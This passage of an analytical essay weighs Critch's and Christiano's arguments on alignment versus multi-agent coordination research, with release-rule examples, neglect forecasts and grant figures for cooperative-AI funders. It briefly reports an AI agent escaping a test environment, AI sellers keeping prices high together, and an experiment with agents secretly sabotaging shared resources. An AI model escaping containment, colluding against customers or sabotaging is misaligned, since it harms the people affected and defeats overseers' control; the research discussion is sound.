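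Suppose a company's AI system starts with 50 points for reliability and 20 for speed, and both scores rise by 5 points a year. Extra alignment research would make reliability rise by 10 points a year instead. Under Critch's rule, the company releases the system when reliability reaches 80. Under Christiano's, it waits until the two scores add up to 130.

| Release rule | Alignment research | Release | Reliability at release | Speed at release |
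|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of 80 | Normal | After 6 years | 80 | 50 |
| Reliability of 80 | Extra | After 3 years | 80 | 35 |
| Total of 130 | Normal | After 6 years | 80 | 50 |
| Total of 130 | Extra | After 4 years | 90 | 40 |

Extra research leads to an earlier release under both rules, but it makes the released system more reliable only under Christiano's. Even then, society gains ten points of reliability but loses two years to prepare. Whether society is better off depends on what people would have done with those two years.

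The required level of reliability can also change. If a regulator raised it from 80 to 90, the company would have to wait two more years at the normal pace of research, but only one more year with the extra research. Alignment research would make a strict rule easier to obey. A commenter on the 2020 post similarly argued that better alignment techniques might legitimize demands that companies stop selling AI that does things nobody wants. The comment applies Critch's own argument about governance demands to a field that Critch had scored very low.

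Critch answered that it is roughly correct to treat reliability as the only factor in decisions about release. Christiano later found this hard to reconcile with the Production Web, where companies adopt less reliable AI because it can do more. Critch replied that he meant only the minimum standard that competition would lead companies to set. He also agreed that it would be good to have better alignment methods by any given release date. The dispute is hard for outsiders to settle because, as Critch noted, confidentiality agreements cover much of the relevant information.

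OpenAI's pause in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a test environment, suggests that some failures can stop a company however capable its models are. That is fairly consistent with a fixed standard, but one pause can't show how high the standard is or whether the company would keep to it with a rival close behind.

### Who should work on what

Critch expected large technology companies to keep funding alignment because they want their systems to do what they are told. He wrote that if they stopped trying, he would send new researchers to alignment instead. His advice was for newcomers, particularly those who would otherwise have worked on making AI more capable, and he wasn't asking Christiano or other alignment researchers to leave the field.

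Christiano was not entirely reassured, because junior researchers were reading these posts, and telling them that their effort would do more good elsewhere is close to telling them not to work on alignment. He also pointed out that the companies in Critch's story try to make their systems do what they want, and fail. If alignment is hard enough, it can be well funded and still need more researchers.

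To estimate how much neglect matters, suppose each doubling of the number of researchers in a field adds the same amount of progress. If 300 people work on alignment and 10 on multi/multi delegation (invented figures), a newcomer adds about 30 times as much progress in multi/multi delegation as in alignment. The same amount of progress in alignment would have to be about 30 times as valuable to make up for this. But this assumes that the two fields respond equally well to extra effort, and the smaller field may be small because nobody has found a good way to make progress in it.

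Shah guessed that alignment was still the better choice for technical research, but he thought each person's own interest in the two subjects mattered more. Critch agreed enthusiastically, and wondered whether he should just ask people to encourage work on both. Shah later wrote that conversations with Critch had persuaded him that the ranking wasn't very important. Following one's interests is sensible advice for an individual, but a funder with a fixed budget still has to decide how much to give each field.

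### Doubts about research on many agents

In 2021 Critch recommended several existing fields, including multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains multiple AI systems in a shared environment. The year before, he had given this field only 2 out of 10 for helpfulness, but 6 out of 10 for how much it teaches researchers about existential risk. He thought people who tried to make a group of AI systems behave well would see for themselves how difficult it is.

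Shulman doubted that such research would help much, because AI systems that serve their users could do it once they were clever enough, and because the more important coordination problems would come earlier, between the people developing AI. Kosoy suggested that people could ask loyal but uncooperative AI to design cooperative AI. The uncooperative systems might also choose to change themselves if they saw some chance that others would do the same. Kosoy found this plausible but wanted more research on it.

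Critch objected to leaving such questions to future AI because people who hadn't studied them couldn't check the answers. Another problem is that AI may greatly speed up research without speeding up the institutions that have to adopt the results. Governments in Geneva discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade before agreeing to start developing rules, and a shortage of research doesn't seem to be the main reason for the delay.

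That example also supports Christiano, who thought it more valuable to improve institutions directly. He also favored making AI better at tasks that help people guide society, but doubted that computer scientists were the best people for either job. He expected coordination between reasonably well-aligned AI systems to be much like coordination between people, so he thought research on existing institutions would usually be worth more than research on multi-agent reinforcement learning. Another commenter replied that nobody could know this before doing some of the research, because experiments might reveal that AI systems coordinate in a damaging way that a particular new regulation could prevent.

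Critch thought Christiano underestimated what technical ideas can do for human institutions. His example was the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically. In the game where two companies decide whether to keep human review, each could deposit 2 points and lose them if it drops review. A company that drops review would then get 2 points instead of 4 if the other keeps it, and −1 instead of 1 if both drop it. Keeping review would still yield 3 points in the first case and 0 in the second, so it would be the better choice in both. The contract needs a reliable way to check whether a company is reviewing its AI's decisions, which is probably harder than writing the program.

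The same contract could hold a cartel together. Two sellers could each put down a deposit that they would lose if they cut their prices, and their customers would have no say. In pricing experiments, AI sellers have kept prices high even without such a contract. Critch warned in 2020 that cooperating machines might shut people out. Kosoy added that if AI systems are badly aligned, it might be better for them to be bad at coordinating.

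Christiano argued more generally that better cooperation helps people solve their problems but also brings many future problems sooner. He thought improving cooperation had a better balance of benefits and drawbacks than giving people bigger brains, but a worse one than making their beliefs more accurate. Critch agreed, but added that some beliefs are self-fulfilling. For example, two companies may both cheat because each expects the other to.

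These doubts apply more to multi-agent reinforcement learning than to coordination research as a whole. Nearly all of them apply to a project that trains machines to strike deals faster, but few apply to one that helps outsiders inspect the deals or gives the people affected a way to object.

### Have the forecasts come true?

In 2021 Critch predicted that researchers who worry about existential risk would neglect multi/multi delegation for at least the next three to five years. A year earlier, Critch had scored how neglected ten fields were in 2015 and 2020 and would be in 2030, with higher scores meaning more neglect.

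| Field | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Minimizing side effects | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
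| Preference learning | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Critch expected all ten fields to attract more attention. He predicted the largest changes after 2020 for interpretability, which companies would need in order to develop their products, and multi-agent reinforcement learning, which is a useful source of training tasks for AI. He didn't expect multi-agent reinforcement learning to become more concerned with society as it grew. His forecast of growth still gives newcomers little reason to enter that field only because it is neglected.

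These scores will be hard to check in 2030 because they partly measure how far a field is from the size Critch wanted, which nobody else can observe. He wrote that he would have given human-robot interaction lower scores of 4, 3 and 2 if he had judged it only by how small it was. He raised them because he wanted all of AI research to move in that direction.

The 2021 prediction is easier to check, at least roughly. The most relevant organization is the Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity that funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. It began in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, according to its job advertisement *Chief Executive Officer*. The Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* records spending of about £92,000 in 2022, £2.35 million in 2023 and £1.73 million in 2024. Its staff grew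 from three to six over the same period, according to Open Charities' *COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*.

Money wasn't the main limit. The Cooperative AI Foundation received just over 350 grant applications in 2024 and funded three, for a total of £657,000, according to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024). It ended the year with £2.7 million in cash, though its reserves policy required only £150,000. It also received 150 applications for its first PhD fellowships and judged 30 percent of them relevant and of high quality. The charity responded by making its guidelines for grant applicants more specific and adding grants for early-career researchers.

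These figures fit equally well with Critch's view that the field lacked trained people and with the view that good projects in it are hard to find. If good projects are hard to find, sending more researchers into the field would achieve less than the argument from neglect suggests.

Larger organizations joined in 2026. On 11 June, Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences and ARIA announced a fund of up to $10 million for research on the safety of large groups of interacting agents. The fund offers grants of up to $1 million for one or two years. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* lists Critch and Krueger's 2020 report among the work it builds on.

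Critch's prediction therefore looks about right for 2024, when the main charity in the field had six employees. It looks weaker by 2026, because researchers concerned with existential risk had published "Gradual Disempowerment" in 2025 and a leading AI company was now paying outsiders to study many-agent problems. The field is still small, but judging how neglected it is relative to alignment would require similar figures for alignment. The existing figures also include any research on groups of agents, much of which has little to do with whether humans stay in control.

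### What the new programs do

The Cooperative AI Foundation has mostly paid for basic university research. It gave $500,000 to a Carnegie Mellon lab that studies the game theory of cooperation between machines, and $450,000 to a project on how well language models negotiate. It also gave Harvard $233,264 for work on methods that combine many people's preferences into one policy for an AI system, by voting or by maximizing the product of everyone's benefits. The Harvard project addresses the multi/single problem that Critch worried about in 2020, while most of the other projects concern how agents treat each other.

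The Cooperative AI Foundation has also held contests to build cooperative agents. The 2024 contest drew 878 entries, but only 15 did better than the strongest comparison agent. The foundation reports that later drafts of the EU's Code of Practice for AI adopted most of the additions it proposed on multi-agent risks. This is an early sign that it has influenced what regulators ask about, but not that it has changed what companies do. The foundation's *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (2025) says it is too early to judge the long-term effects of many of its grants.

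AI has since advanced faster than the charity expected, and the charity acknowledges that its activities and research priorities may have to change. Its first chief executive, Brigit Goebelbecker, was due to arrive in October 2026 from the UK AI Security Institute, which had grown from dozens to hundreds of staff in the previous two years. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) quotes Gillian Hadfield, the board's chair, as saying that the charity should now speed up and expand its work.

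The $10 million fund has more practical aims. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) sets out four kinds of project:

- Realistic test environments, such as simulated marketplaces.
- Research on how groups of agents gain abilities or become unstable.
- Tests of the systems through which agents prove their identity, build a reputation and make commitments.
- Ways to monitor groups of agents in use and limit the harm they do.

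Google DeepMind says that people lack the tools to predict, measure and monitor sudden changes in how large groups of agents behave, and that most safety tests examine one model at a time. The fund's organizers expect companies to solve some of these problems for commercial reasons, and want to fund work on the rest. This is close to Critch's argument about third parties. A company has good reason to make its own agents work together, but much less reason to study how they interact with everyone else's.

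None of the four kinds of project directly concerns whether people keep their jobs, votes or property. People could lose influence over the economy even while a monitoring system showed a million agents trading smoothly and obeying their owners. Researchers working on gradual disempowerment are trying to address this problem, so far mainly by proposing ways to measure human influence and studying how people use AI.

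One research group has also begun to test whether democratic procedures can withstand sabotage. It regards democracy as a process that should lead to good decisions whoever takes part, much like the protective processes that Critch described. In its experiment, ten AI agents decided over 30 rounds how to invest shared resources, while up to 90 percent of them secretly tried to waste the resources. The group compared direct votes, elected representatives and a system in which agents could delegate their votes to others with good records. The procedures failed only when a very large share of the agents were saboteurs. But the saboteurs kept drifting into cooperation despite their instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how real institutions would cope with determined saboteurs.

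The Australian government has taken an approach closer to ordinary risk management. In August 2026 the Gradient Institute, a research organization, completed *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* for the country's industry department. It sorts uses of AI agents by how much authority the participants share. An insurer that runs all the agents in its claims department can change or stop any of them. In a marketplace with common rules, each company controls only its own agents and needs the others to cooperate. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents, and there are some risks that no existing organization can address.

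This gives companies and officials a practical way to find out who could act on a given risk. It does not recommend policies, and it leaves out cases in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules. Those cases matter a great deal to Critch's argument, because competition gives companies and countries a reason to break such rules or never to agree on them.
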